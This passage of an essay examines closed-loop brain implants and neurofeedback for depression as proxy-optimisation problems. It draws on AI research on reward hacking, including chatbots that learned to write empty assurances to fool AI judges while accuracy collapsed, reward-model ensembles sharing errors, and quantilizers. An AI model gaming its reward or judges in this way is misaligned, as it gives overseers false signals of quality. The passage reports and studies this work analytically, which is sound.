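According to the case history quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), the patient ran the current at 75% of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength. At her worst she did this all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She carried on despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, and tampered with the device to make it stronger. Portenoy and colleagues also found that, during stimulation, the left side of her body became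 weak and numb and her verbal abilities declined.

Her heavy use is poor evidence that the device was good for her, or even that she enjoyed it. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early study of two patients, reports that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. At times the woman begged for limits on her access, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back. Her demands conflicted with those pleas, whereas the German man's request did not conflict with anything else he is known to have wanted. Parfit's view gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, so on that view her pleas for limits should count for more than her demands.

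That case involved one patient, whose electrode was in a region that depression researchers do not target. The UCSF patient had no dial, but a closed-loop device might encourage similar learning without one. In 1969 the neuroscientist Eberhard Fetz showed that monkeys could learn to make a single neuron fire faster when they were rewarded with food. The UCSF device stimulates reward-related tissue immediately after gamma power crosses a threshold. If the stimulation is rewarding, the patient's brain could learn to produce more of the gamma activity that marks her low mood.

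Scangos and colleagues do not report that the device trained their patient to be depressed. She could not feel the bursts of stimulation, and she recovered, which she probably would not have done under such training. A steady rise in detections might be an early sign of this learning, but it could also indicate tolerance.

### Training people to change the signal

Neurofeedback gives a better idea of what people can learn. Researchers show participants a live measure of their own brain activity and reward them for changing it. If changing the signal were enough, the participants who learn to do it should get better.

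Wang, Hui and colleagues tested this in Hong Kong with children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback* (2026). The children watched a plane that moved forward when one part of their alpha rhythm grew stronger relative to slower activity. For the sham group, a recording of another child's brain activity controlled the plane. After eight sessions, 21 of the 26 children with real feedback had learned to change the signal, compared with about a third of the 22 in the sham group.

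Parents in both groups reported large improvements in symptoms, with almost no difference between the groups (an effect size of 0.06, p = 0.88). The parents could not reliably tell which feedback their child had received. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, since it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.83 standard deviations or more. Children with real feedback got faster on two tests of motor speed, so the training may have had some effect.

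The result is also a reason for caution about studies without a comparison group. *EEG Neurofeedback for Major Depressive Disorder*, a review, found that depression eased in all 11 studies that reported outcomes, which included 175 patients in total. But in Hong Kong, children improved even when their feedback came from someone else's brain.

Two randomised trials in depression had different results. In *Randomized Clinical Trial of Real-Time fMRI Amygdala Neurofeedback for Major Depressive Disorder*, Young, Siegle and colleagues (2017) used a brain scanner to train 36 unmedicated adults. About half learned to raise activity in the amygdala while recalling happy memories. The others received feedback from a parietal region not thought to regulate emotion. A week after the second session, the average MADRS depression score had fallen from 23.5 to 11.9 in the amygdala group and from 23.8 to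 21.9 in the control group. Twelve patients in the amygdala group responded, compared with two in the control group.

The amygdala group also kept its new level of activity when the feedback was off, and recalled more specific happy memories in a separate test. (Here a stronger response in the amygdala was the goal, whereas the UCSF device treats high gamma power there as a sign of trouble. The two methods measure different things, but they are a reminder that activity in a region isn't good or bad in itself.)

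In *Targeting the affective brain*, Mehler, Sokunbi and colleagues (2018) tested whether it matters which brain region depressed patients learn to control. They trained one group to raise activity in emotion areas and another to raise it in an area that responds to pictures of places. Among the 32 patients who completed the trial, both groups learned to do this equally well. Depression scores fell by 42% in the emotion group and 44% in the places group.

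Mehler and colleagues suggest that succeeding at the task may itself be therapeutic. In their trial, patients whose confidence in their ability to cope had risen more were less depressed at the end. This could also explain the earlier positive trial by Young and colleagues, because their control group raised its parietal activity only near the end of training and so had less success. But the patients in Mehler's trial who trained the place area were imagining relaxing scenes, which might help by itself. That trial also had no sham group, so hope could explain some of the improvement in both groups. A 200-person trial of the amygdala method should give a firmer answer about whether it works. Tundra Space's *Amygdala Neurofeedback for Depression* lists it as due to finish in April 2028.

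Some evidence suggests that it matters which signal is changed. In *Paving the way for precision treatment of psychiatric symptoms* (Taylor, Oka and colleagues, 2026), 68 people with mild symptoms and no diagnosis trained to change the connectivity between two brain regions, and earned more money for better scores. Those whose connectivity changed more in the intended direction also brooded less, but their anxiety showed no such pattern. General optimism would probably have affected both brooding and anxiety. However, every participant had the real training, so the correlation could have other causes.

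### Bose's argument about wearables

Some companies sell the same idea to healthy people, as headbands and ear clips that reward a calm brain or steady breathing. In Bose (2026), *Why Meditation Wearables Fail*, Joy Bose, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, argues that these devices reward the wrong quantity. He writes the problem as

arg max_π E_π[R_proxy] ≉ arg max_π E_π[V_target].

Here π is the user's strategy, R_proxy is the score from the device, V_target is the benefit she wants, and E is the average result of the strategy. The formula states that the strategy with the best average score is not close to the one that benefits her most. Bose expects three kinds of failure:

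- Proxy mismatch, when the signal does not correspond to the benefit. A headband may register the same "calm" in a drowsy person as in someone meditating.
- Strategy shortcutting, when the user finds an easier way to get the score, such as holding her jaw in a certain position or suppressing her emotions. She may not realise that she is doing it.
- Transfer failure, when she is calm with the device on and no different without it.

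The second of these resembles the adversarial Goodhart effect, except that the user has no wish to deceive anyone.

Bose proposes a device that does nothing except sound a neutral tone when the user's mind wanders, and a ten-week test of whether she learns from it. For the first two weeks, the device records without giving cues, to measure how long she takes to notice that she is distracted. She then trains with the device for six weeks, with one session a week without cues. In the last two weeks, she meditates without the device, prompted only by questions from an app. The device has succeeded only if she now notices her distraction sooner than she did at the start.

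This is one author's argument, with no new data, and parts of it go too far. The formula doesn't show how much the user loses, because two different strategies can be almost equally good for her. For example, someone who breathes slowly while planning her shopping may still get most of the relaxation she wanted. Removing the reward doesn't remove every shortcut either, since a user could learn to avoid the tone by suppressing whatever triggers it.

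Two trials contradict Bose's further claim that clinical neurofeedback is judged by what happens during sessions. The Hong Kong trial used parents' ratings of their children, and Young and colleagues measured depression a week after training ended. In the trial by Mehler and colleagues, patients could not reliably raise activity in the target area during the session without feedback, yet their depression scores were still lower at week 18, so a test of that skill alone would have missed the improvement.

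Bose's argument applies only partly to implants. Wearables teach people through feedback they can see or hear, but patients may not notice an implant's current, so they have less opportunity to learn a shortcut. The risk that the proxy doesn't match what it is meant to measure is as serious for an implant as for a headband. Bose also says that software should never adjust the strength of stimulation in response to a brain reading, because the stimulator could optimise the proxy. The UCSF device would meet this rule because its software changes only the timing of stimulation, but Fang and Yang's simulated controller would not.

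The test without the device needs the most revision. A meditation headband should teach a skill that lasts, but an implant, like a pair of glasses, can be successful even if it helps only while in use. The Zhejiang patient's symptoms returned after doctors switched off the current, which was a sign that the treatment had been working. Switching off an implant shows whether the patient still needs it, but her doctors have to look at how she lives while it is on to learn whether it is improving her life.

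## Targets built from several measures

An implant that acts on one signal doesn't measure the rest of the patient's life. Developers could add other measures, such as how well she sleeps or how often she sees friends, and use them either as part of the device's target or to check the result. Extra measures can catch failures that a single signal misses, but they help much less if they all go wrong in the same way.

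### Four rules and one patient

Suppose a patient tries three stimulation settings for a month each. For each setting, her doctor records how much four measures have changed since before treatment, in standard deviations, scored so that higher is better. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Setting | Signal | Self-rating | Sleep | Social contact | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
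| Low | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Medium | +1.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| High | +2.0 | +1.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

A device that maximised only the signal or only the self-rating would select the high setting, at which she sleeps worse and sees less of other people. A device that maximised the average of all four measures would also select it, because the large gains on the signal and the self-rating outweigh the losses. In an average, enough improvement on one measure can offset a decline on another, whether or not she would accept the exchange.

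Another rule is to improve one measure while keeping the others above a minimum. If the device maximises her self-rating but may not let sleep or social contact fall by more than 0.3, it chooses the medium setting. The UCSF team set a similar rule by hand when it capped the number of daily bursts, which protected its patient's sleep.

It is hard to know how far an implant should push a measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a related method from AI training, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. Developers raise a proxy score until a more reliable score stops improving, then train new models only up to that point. An implant team could not ethically find the limit this way, because it would have to push a patient past it.

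A more cautious device would optimise whichever measure is worst. It would choose the low setting, the only one at which nothing declines. But this rule is very sensitive to noise. If four measures have independent, normally distributed errors and nothing has really changed, the worst will on average read about one standard deviation too low. A friend's move to another city could also lower social contact for months, and the device would keep adjusting the current to correct a problem that stimulation cannot fix.

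Finally, the team could adjust the device using some measures and judge the result by held-out ones, which never influence the device. Adjusting it by the signal and the self-rating leads to the high setting, and the doctor then finds that sleep and social contact have each fallen by 0.6. This gives her a reason to look for a better setting, though it doesn't identify one. If she keeps changing the settings until sleep and social contact look good, they become targets too, and she needs new held-out measures.

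*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses held-out judging in chatbot training. Every 20 training steps, the researchers grade the chatbot's answers with both the AI judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from a different family of models. They treat a widening gap between the two scores as a warning sign, but they don't interpret the gap's size, because one judge may simply be more generous. Similarly, a doctor need not worry about a steady gap between a patient's ratings of her month and her sister's ratings of it, but should investigate if the two begin to diverge.

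### Errors that the measures share

Averaging works by letting errors cancel. Here an error is the difference between a measure's reading and the patient's actual wellbeing, with both on the same scale. Suppose there are k measures, each has error variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum consists of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives

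variance of the average's error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

The table shows how much of a single measure's error variance remains.

| Number of measures | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 62.5% | 85% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

When the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5, averaging four measures leaves 62.5% of the error variance of a single measure, and adding more measures never brings it below 50%. Two measures with unrelated errors are enough to reach 50%. If their errors tend to run in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.5, two measures leave only 25%.

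Averaging several measures helps less when a team tries many settings and keeps the one that looks best. Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, if errors are not too extreme, the chosen setting's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where K is the number of settings tried and v is essentially the error variance of the average. Because this limit depends on the square root of v, going from one measure to four lowers it by only 21% when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5.

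The formula concerns correlations between the measures' errors, not between the measures themselves. Two good measures of wellbeing should agree because both track wellbeing. Nobody can calculate the errors without already knowing the patient's wellbeing.

Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the measures cannot be detected from the measures alone. Suppose three measures of a patient's wellbeing read 68, 70 and 72. Her wellbeing might be 70 and all three nearly right, or it might be 60 and the implant's current might have raised all three by about ten points. The readings are the same either way, so close agreement does not rule out a large shared error.

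Detecting an error that all the measures share requires an outside measure or further assumptions. But if the outside measure is noisy, its noise looks the same as a shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. In their tests, the scores of two AI judges from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, so the judges could not both be good measures of the open-ended answers.

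Stimulation can also create errors that the measures share. If the current made a patient elated and restless, her self-rating, activity level and speed of speech might all rise together. A team that had checked these measures before treatment, and found their errors largely unrelated, would then overestimate how well combining them protects against error.

### What happened when AI developers combined reward models

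AI developers have tested several of these rules by combining reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with five reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. A larger "gold" model again stood in for human judgment. To imitate disagreement between people, they made a quarter of the training labels wrong.

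They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers by the plain average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With the wrong labels included, maximising the plain average still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules prevented it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot.

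This experiment treated the gold model as the truth, so it could not detect any flaw that the gold model shared with the other five. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on people's actual preferences and looked for shared flaws. Combining five models again helped, and helped more when the models had been trained separately from the start. In one task, summaries chosen by the average of five such models beat the original chatbot's 90% of the time, compared with about 85% for a typical single model.

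Averaging five reward models could not remove several bad habits, because all five gave higher scores to answers that had them. Chatbots trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the training comparisons had that format. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models make the same errors when scoring answers very unlike those they were trained on.

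Taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other rules in this study, although it had worked well for Coste and colleagues. Afrin and Shihab ran a small test that chose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. No rule for combining five judges clearly beat the plain average, but the chatbot's answers were right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed modest differences. Still, the choice of rule seems to matter less than whether the judges make different mistakes.

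AI judges tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the shared-error formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges.

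The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The judges shared these errors even though nobody was optimising a chatbot against them.

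Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a small language model when AI judges rated its answers to school maths problems as correct. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose above 90% but later collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the scores of four judges from different developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

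Showing the judge the true answer in a small share of cases helped more than adding three judges. Accuracy stayed stable when true answers were given in 10% of the evaluations and declined only slightly at 1%. This result does not transfer directly to implants, because there is no answer key for a person's wellbeing. The nearest equivalent is an occasional, thorough assessment of how the patient is living, which will have errors of its own.

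An ensemble can also fail when its training data is flawed. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three reward-model designs, one of which averages the internal weights of several models. All three gave higher scores to biased answers, and training a model to raise those scores made the bias more common. If a patient consistently rates agitation as feeling well, several decoders trained on her ratings would all make the same mistake.

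A target split into many criteria can also leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), AI judges using a list of criteria preferred a chatbot's answers after training, while judges without the list preferred its answers from before training. The later answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Stronger judges did not solve the problem when the list omitted important failings. A depression scale with no item for emotional blunting has the same weakness, however many other items it includes.

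*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports training with criteria written by experts. The researchers then read a sample of answers set aside for checking and found no systematic loss of quality. This suggests that long lists of criteria can work when they are carefully written, though it is weaker evidence than an independent test because the researchers were checking their own method.

### Which measures to add

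A useful extra measure for an implant covers something the signal misses, is available often enough to act on, and is hard for the stimulation current to change directly. The table gives ratings for seven candidates on these three points. The ratings are rough because they depend on where the electrodes are.

| Measure | What it mainly captures | How often | Can the current change it without improving her life? |
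|---|---|---|---|
| Second brain signal | Another symptom, such as anxiety | Continuously | Easily |
| Momentary self-report | How she feels now | A few times a day | Yes, for example through brief elation |
| Sleep and activity | Rest, daily rhythm, movement | Continuously | Yes |
| Speech | Pace, pauses, tone | Daily | Yes |
| Facial expression | Visible emotion | At each filmed interview | Yes, at some sites |
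| Daily functioning | Work, care of others, friendships | Weekly or monthly | Less easily |
| Life satisfaction | Her overall verdict | Every few months | Partly, through her mood |

Parastarfeizabadi and Kouzani (2019), in *A Miniature Dual-Biomarker-Based Sensing and Conditioning Device for Closed-Loop DBS*, use Parkinson's disease to argue for measuring a second brain signal. Slowness and stiffness seem to arise separately from tremor, so one signal may not track all three. Their sensor records both slow field potentials and the fast spikes of neurons. They designed it for small animals and tested it on the bench and in salt water, so their work shows that such a sensor can be built but doesn't show whether a second signal helps patients.

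In depression, a separate anxiety signal might have helped Alagapan's patient whose anxiety rose while the recovery signal looked good. But if both signals come from electrodes close to the stimulation, the current could disturb both. Feeding more brain activity into the same decoder is not enough either. All 20 features behind Alagapan's recovery signal depended on the same labelled weeks, so any mistake in those labels affected the whole signal.

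Momentary self-report is the easiest way to ask about anxiety, loneliness or numbness, which the device cannot reliably infer from gamma power. Sleep is especially useful alongside self-report because hypomania tends to raise a patient's self-ratings while she sleeps less. A device that measured both would be somewhat less likely to mistake hypomania for recovery. Activity is less helpful because people move more in both hypomania and recovery. Speech has a different weakness because continuous DBS may make it worse, according to Parastarfeizabadi and Kouzani.

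Daily functioning, such as working, cooking for her children or visiting friends, is a good check on the device because it depends partly on other people and on the patient's circumstances, so six seconds of current cannot change it directly. But it changes slowly, and a patient can lose her job for reasons unrelated to her health. A hypomanic patient may also be very sociable for a few weeks. Life satisfaction can include whatever the patient cares about most, but her mood affects her answer.

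The measures that a device can read most often are mostly the ones that the current can change most directly. A sensible approach would be to steer stimulation by brain activity and momentary self-report, set minimum levels for sleep and freedom from anxiety, and keep daily functioning and life satisfaction out of the targets so that they can be used to judge the result every few months. The UCSF team did a small part of this by training on brief self-ratings and judging the result by the MADRS, but both mainly measure symptoms.

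### A test case: the face

The facial measure in Alagapan and colleagues' study is a good test of whether a second measure is independent. The team filmed patients' weekly interviews, and software estimated 18 kinds of facial movement along with gaze and head position. The researchers used these estimates to calculate 1,073 features for each five-minute stretch of video. They selected the features that differed most between the first and last four weeks of the 24-week treatment period, and used them to train a separate classifier for each of the five patients who recovered in the typical way.

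The face classifiers distinguished the two periods with an average area under the curve of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the brain decoder. This does not mean that faces are more informative, because the brain decoder was tested on a patient who was not in its training data, while each face classifier was tested on new stretches of video from the same person it was trained on. The 0.95 is also too high if stretches from one interview ended up in both the training and the test data.

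The comparison with the brain signal is more interesting because it covers the weeks in between, which were not used to train either measure. Over those weeks, the two measures changed together (P = 0.01). Patients whose brain signal switched to recovery earlier also tended to show the switch earlier in their faces, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (P = 0.037). A rank correlation compares only the order in which the five patients switched, so it would be just as high if every face had changed a month after the signal.

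When a brain recording and a video agree, an equipment fault is a less likely explanation, since a loose wire would affect the recording but not the patient's expression. But both measures were trained on the same labels, from the same weeks of treatment, so slow changes unrelated to mood could make both look accurate, as they could for the brain signal alone. For instance, a patient might look more relaxed on film because she had grown comfortable with her interviewer.

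The current could also cause shared error. Alagapan and colleagues note that stimulating the cingulum bundle, one of the fibre tracts they targeted, directly affects pathways to the nuclei that control the eyes and upper face. The changes that the patients had in common were mainly movements in that part of the face. Stimulation might therefore alter a patient's expression and brain recordings without making her feel better.

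The timing suggests that an immediate effect of the current on patients' faces does not explain the agreement. All five patients had the current on from the first week, but their faces changed at different times. An immediate effect would have been present in both training periods, so the classifiers could not have used it to tell the periods apart. However, the voltage also rose, from 3.5 volts to 4.4 on average, so the later weeks combined better mood with stronger stimulation. A direct effect that grew with the voltage, or built up slowly, could still explain part of the agreement.

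Alagapan and colleagues think the pattern of facial changes reflects a return of emotional expression, because it was similar on both sides of the face and unlike deliberate movement. They may well be right, since the patients' Hamilton scores also improved greatly. To check, researchers could film patients while changing the voltage without telling them. If their upper faces changed within minutes but they reported feeling no different, the facial measure would partly reflect the current. Researchers could also check whether the same changes appear in people who recover with medication or ECT.

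Until someone does this, the face is useful for describing recovery but is a weak independent check on this implant. It might be a better check on a device that stimulates elsewhere.

### The costs of measuring more

Anyone who combines measures has to decide how much each one matters. In the example with three settings, the high setting scores best when all the measures have equal weight. If sleep and social contact each count twice as much as the signal and the self-rating, the weighted averages become 0.35 for low, 0.30 for medium and 0.20 for high, so the low setting scores best. No experiment can establish which weights are right. A hedonist would give most weight to how the patient feels, while someone with an objective list theory might insist that friendship count too.

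Equal weights are a value judgment too, and so is the choice of units. A standard deviation of social contact might be one phone call a week for an isolated patient and several evenings out for a sociable one. If the device measures change in standard deviations, it gives these two changes the same importance. Setting a floor for each measure avoids having to decide how much sleep a gain in mood is worth, but someone still has to decide how much lost sleep is too much.

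Measurement also takes up the patient's time and attention. The UCSF patient completed about two surveys a day at home. If each survey had ten questions, a patient answering at that rate would answer 7,300 questions a year. She may get tired of this and stop. Missing answers can also mislead, because if she skips the survey on her worst days, her average will overstate how well she is. Passive sensors take less effort, but a microphone or camera that tracks her mood also records her family and friends, who have not volunteered for a trial.

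A company that tests more measures also has more chances to find a favourable result by luck. Requiring every measure to improve would nearly eliminate this risk but could reject a good device. If a trial had four measures, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, and the tests were independent, all four would detect it only 41% of the time.

Floors cause false alarms in everyday use. With three floors, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any week, a patient would have at least one false alarm in about 14% of weeks, or roughly seven weeks a year. Waiting for two bad weeks in a row would prevent most of these, but a real decline would then last a week longer before anyone acted. A trial team can limit such problems by fixing the weights, floors and main outcome before the first patient starts treatment. It should also publish every measure separately, because an average of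 +0.6 alone does not show that the patient is sleeping badly and seeing fewer people.

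## Limits, outside checks and the patient's say

Developers can also keep a device's target but limit how much the device does to reach it, or check periodically whether the patient is doing as well as the signal suggests. Neither requires agreement on what makes a life go well, though someone still has to decide what counts as harm.

### Limits on what the device may try

The simplest limits restrict how much stimulation a device can deliver. The UCSF device could deliver only 300 bursts a day, and the Duke controller could not exceed the current that clinicians had chosen. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a way to set limits for Parkinson's disease. Sensors on the patient's body track tremor or walking while a clinician tries different currents, and the device may then use only the range that worked. Finding that range would take much longer for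 depression, because treatments generally take four to eight weeks to work, according to Krystal and colleagues. Testing five currents for six weeks each would take about seven months.

Limits such as a cap on an implant's daily bursts can't protect a patient from a mistake that lies within them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this weakness of limits with a small calculated example in which an AI system chooses among five outputs. Before optimisation, the average true value of its choices is 0.31. One flawed proxy for this value gives high scores to rare, poor outputs. Optimising it freely raises the true value to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while a method that can make only limited changes ends at 0.60. Another proxy's error lies close to the system's normal behaviour, and there the limited method reaches a proxy score of 0.87 but a true value of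 only 0.04.

A doctor could also stop raising the current once the patient's MADRS score is good enough, for example below 10. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true benefit can change as optimisation increases: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Stopping early protects a patient whose benefit would later fall, but deprives her of further improvement if it would have kept rising. A patient who would feel worse for a week before improving would miss the benefit if her doctor stopped at the first bad rating.

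*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a general argument for restraint. It proves that, however little information a proxy carries about the true goal, some proxy will improve on current performance if the system's capabilities are limited enough. But the proof shows only that such a proxy exists, and gamma power might not be one.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise version of stopping at good enough, called a quantilizer. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of ordinary options instead of taking the one with the highest score, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. An implant could use the same method.

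1. A doctor lists the settings she already considers safe and how often she would normally choose each one.
2. A program ranks them by how well they improve the signal.
3. It keeps the best fraction q and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining settings at random, in proportion to how often the doctor would have chosen it.

Discarding the other settings makes each remaining one more likely, but never by more than a factor of 1/q. If the settings have hidden costs that the score leaves out, then

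expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the doctor's ordinary choice.

Suppose a doctor considers 200 settings safe and would choose each equally often. Two of them dull the patient's emotions, an effect her depression scale does not measure, and each would lower her wellbeing by 10 points. With q = 0.1, the program picks from the 20 settings with the best scores. The table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the two harmful settings have the best scores, which is the worst case.

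| Way of choosing | Chance of a harmful setting | Expected harm | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 200 | 1% | 0.1 points | Average |
| Any of the best 20 | 10% | 1 point | About 1.7 standard deviations better |
| The best one | 100% | 10 points | About 2.7 standard deviations better |

The quantilizer achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement in the score and cuts the worst-case harm by nine-tenths. But how well the limit protects the patient depends on the doctor's list. If 20 of her 200 settings dulled emotion and those 20 had the best scores, the quantilizer would always choose a harmful one, just as a program that took the top score would.

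The calculation also assumes that hidden effects are never good. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, extends the guarantee to cases where they can be. If ordinary settings have an average hidden harm of k, and a hidden benefit can be at most c, the limit on expected harm becomes

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.1, c = 1 and q = 0.1, the limit rises from 1 point to 10, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. If 90% of the settings each did 1 point of hidden good and the other 10% each did 10 points of hidden harm, the average harm would be only 0.1 points. Carey shows that a quantilizer has no guarantee when there is no limit on hidden benefits or harms.

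Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If harm came only from using two particular settings in a row, each could become ten times as likely, so the pair could become a hundred times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated choices but assumes that harms are independent, which is doubtful for a brain that adapts to stimulation over months. The guarantee would therefore be much stronger for a doctor who chose a setting once a month than for a device that chose one for every burst.

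Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, using recordings of people playing them. In the pinball game, a program can score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. In all three games, the quantilizers did better at the designer's real goal than programs that maximised the score. They clearly beat simple imitation of the human players in only one game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. If the human players stand for careful doctors, the results favour a quantilizer over maximising the score, but don't show that it would improve on a doctor's usual choice.

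### Switching the current off

A blinded period without stimulation tests whether the current is helping. The clearest published example is the European trial that first treated patients openly. Sixteen of its 25 patients then had six weeks of active stimulation and six of sham, in random order, according to Psychiatric News (2016). Their average Hamilton depression score was 13.6 with active stimulation and 23.1 with sham, the Congress of Neurological Surgeons reports. This large difference is good evidence that the current reduced depression ratings. It can't show whether the patients' lives improved or whether sensing the brain would add anything. Testing the value of sensing requires a sham biomarker.

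Randomised withdrawal shows whether patients who are already well still need stimulation, by comparing continuing treatment with stopping it. Puigdemont and colleagues used this design to test stimulation of the subcallosal cingulate in *A randomized double-blind crossover trial of deep brain stimulation* (2015). *A Decade of Progress in Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subcallosal Cingulate* reports that remission lasted in four of five patients during three months of active stimulation, but in only two during sham. The same review describes a 27-year-old whose symptoms worsened when the battery ran out after two years of stimulation, and improved once doctors replaced it.

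A relapse after the current is switched off can put the patient in danger, though it doesn't count against an implant as it would against a meditation wearable in Bose's test. In an early trial of 17 patients, the investigators planned a blinded period with the current off. The first three patients to enter it relapsed within two weeks. They did not improve immediately when the current came back on, and their distress and suicidal thoughts increased. The investigators cancelled this part of the trial for the other patients.

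Drug trials also suggest that patients who stop treatment may not recover again when they restart it. *Loss of responsiveness on reinstatement of antidepressants after treatment interruption* describes a duloxetine trial in which 26% of patients relapsed and then did not respond when they restarted the drug. Some of them might have stopped responding even without the interruption, so the figure doesn't measure the harm caused by stopping. It is still a reason to tell patients that switching an implant back on may not restore their recovery.

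Relapses are also hard to interpret. *Aripiprazole in the Maintenance Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* argues that stopping a drug abruptly can itself provoke a relapse, so a drug that doesn't prevent relapses can appear to. If the brain reacts similarly to a sudden loss of stimulation, lowering an implant's current gradually would reduce this risk.

A patient who stays well after treatment stops may still have benefited from it. In *A double-blind, placebo-controlled, randomised withdrawal study of adjunctive brexpiprazole maintenance treatment*, patients who stopped the drug took about as long to relapse as those who continued. The researchers caution that relapses were rare and that the trial may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. Brain plasticity could also keep a patient with an implant well for a while after the current stops.

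Ordinary events can also obscure the results of a short test. In the pilot study *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, two patients got worse during a blinded month without stimulation and recovered when it resumed. A third had a difficult month in her personal life, which may have masked any effect.

Patients may also leave before the test is complete. *No Consistent Antidepressant Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation of the Bed Nucleus* describes a trial in which only three people finished all four blinded blocks. One person left the sham block because their mood had deteriorated badly, and others stopped active blocks because of side effects. A trial has to let people leave, and its investigators should count an early exit as a result instead of missing data.

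Pauses of a few minutes seem much safer. Alagapan and colleagues switched off the current for each weekly recording and report no clinical harm from short interruptions. Researchers can check a signal during such a pause, but it is far too short to test whether a recovery depends on the current.

### Fresh ratings and blinded judges

Re-testing a decoder involves much less risk. The patient rates her mood while the device records, and the team checks whether the signal still relates to her ratings as it did before. This can detect drift, a faulty lead, or a change in the signal caused by the current.

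A useful test needs more ratings than the original had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the UCSF patient's correlation from 0.89 to 0.5, the team would need about 50 new ratings to compare with the original 16, assuming the ratings are independent. At two a day, collecting them would take less than a month.

Successful treatment makes the correlation between the signal and mood misleading. When a patient is well, her mood varies less, so noise makes up a larger share of the variation in the signal. If her mood swings halved and nothing else changed, the correlation would drop from 0.89 to about 0.70, even though the relationship between the signal and her mood was the same. The team should therefore also check the average signal at each level of mood, which would not change.

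The ratings could also be wrong. If the current has made a patient elated, retraining the decoder on her new ratings would make it classify elation as health. Ratings by a clinician who can't see the signal or the settings provide a partial check. Alagapan and colleagues had an independent rater score the patients every week. That protects against bias from a psychiatrist who has seen a good signal and so interprets the patient's answers too favorably. But there was no sham group, so the rater could still have expected every patient to improve.

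A relative or an employer who doesn't know the device's settings could report on the patient's daily life, providing measures that the device isn't set to improve. They might notice, for instance, that she has stopped seeing friends, even if she feels fine. These reports reduce her privacy, so she should choose who reports and what they may discuss. Judges who don't know the settings also need a way to alert someone who does if the patient may be suicidal.

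In the review *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, Miao (2026) lists biomarker validation and long-term device stability among the remaining problems. Miao also claims that closed-loop systems have demonstrably outperformed open-loop ones. That claim is too strong for depression, because the UCSF team has not yet reported how the real biomarker compared with the sham one.

### A doctor who sees the signal

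Alagapan and colleagues propose that the implant send its recovery signal to a doctor, who would decide whether to change the current. An automatic controller can only change the current, but a doctor could also decide that the patient needs something else. If the signal worsened after a bereavement, for example, she could offer more frequent appointments and leave the stimulation alone.

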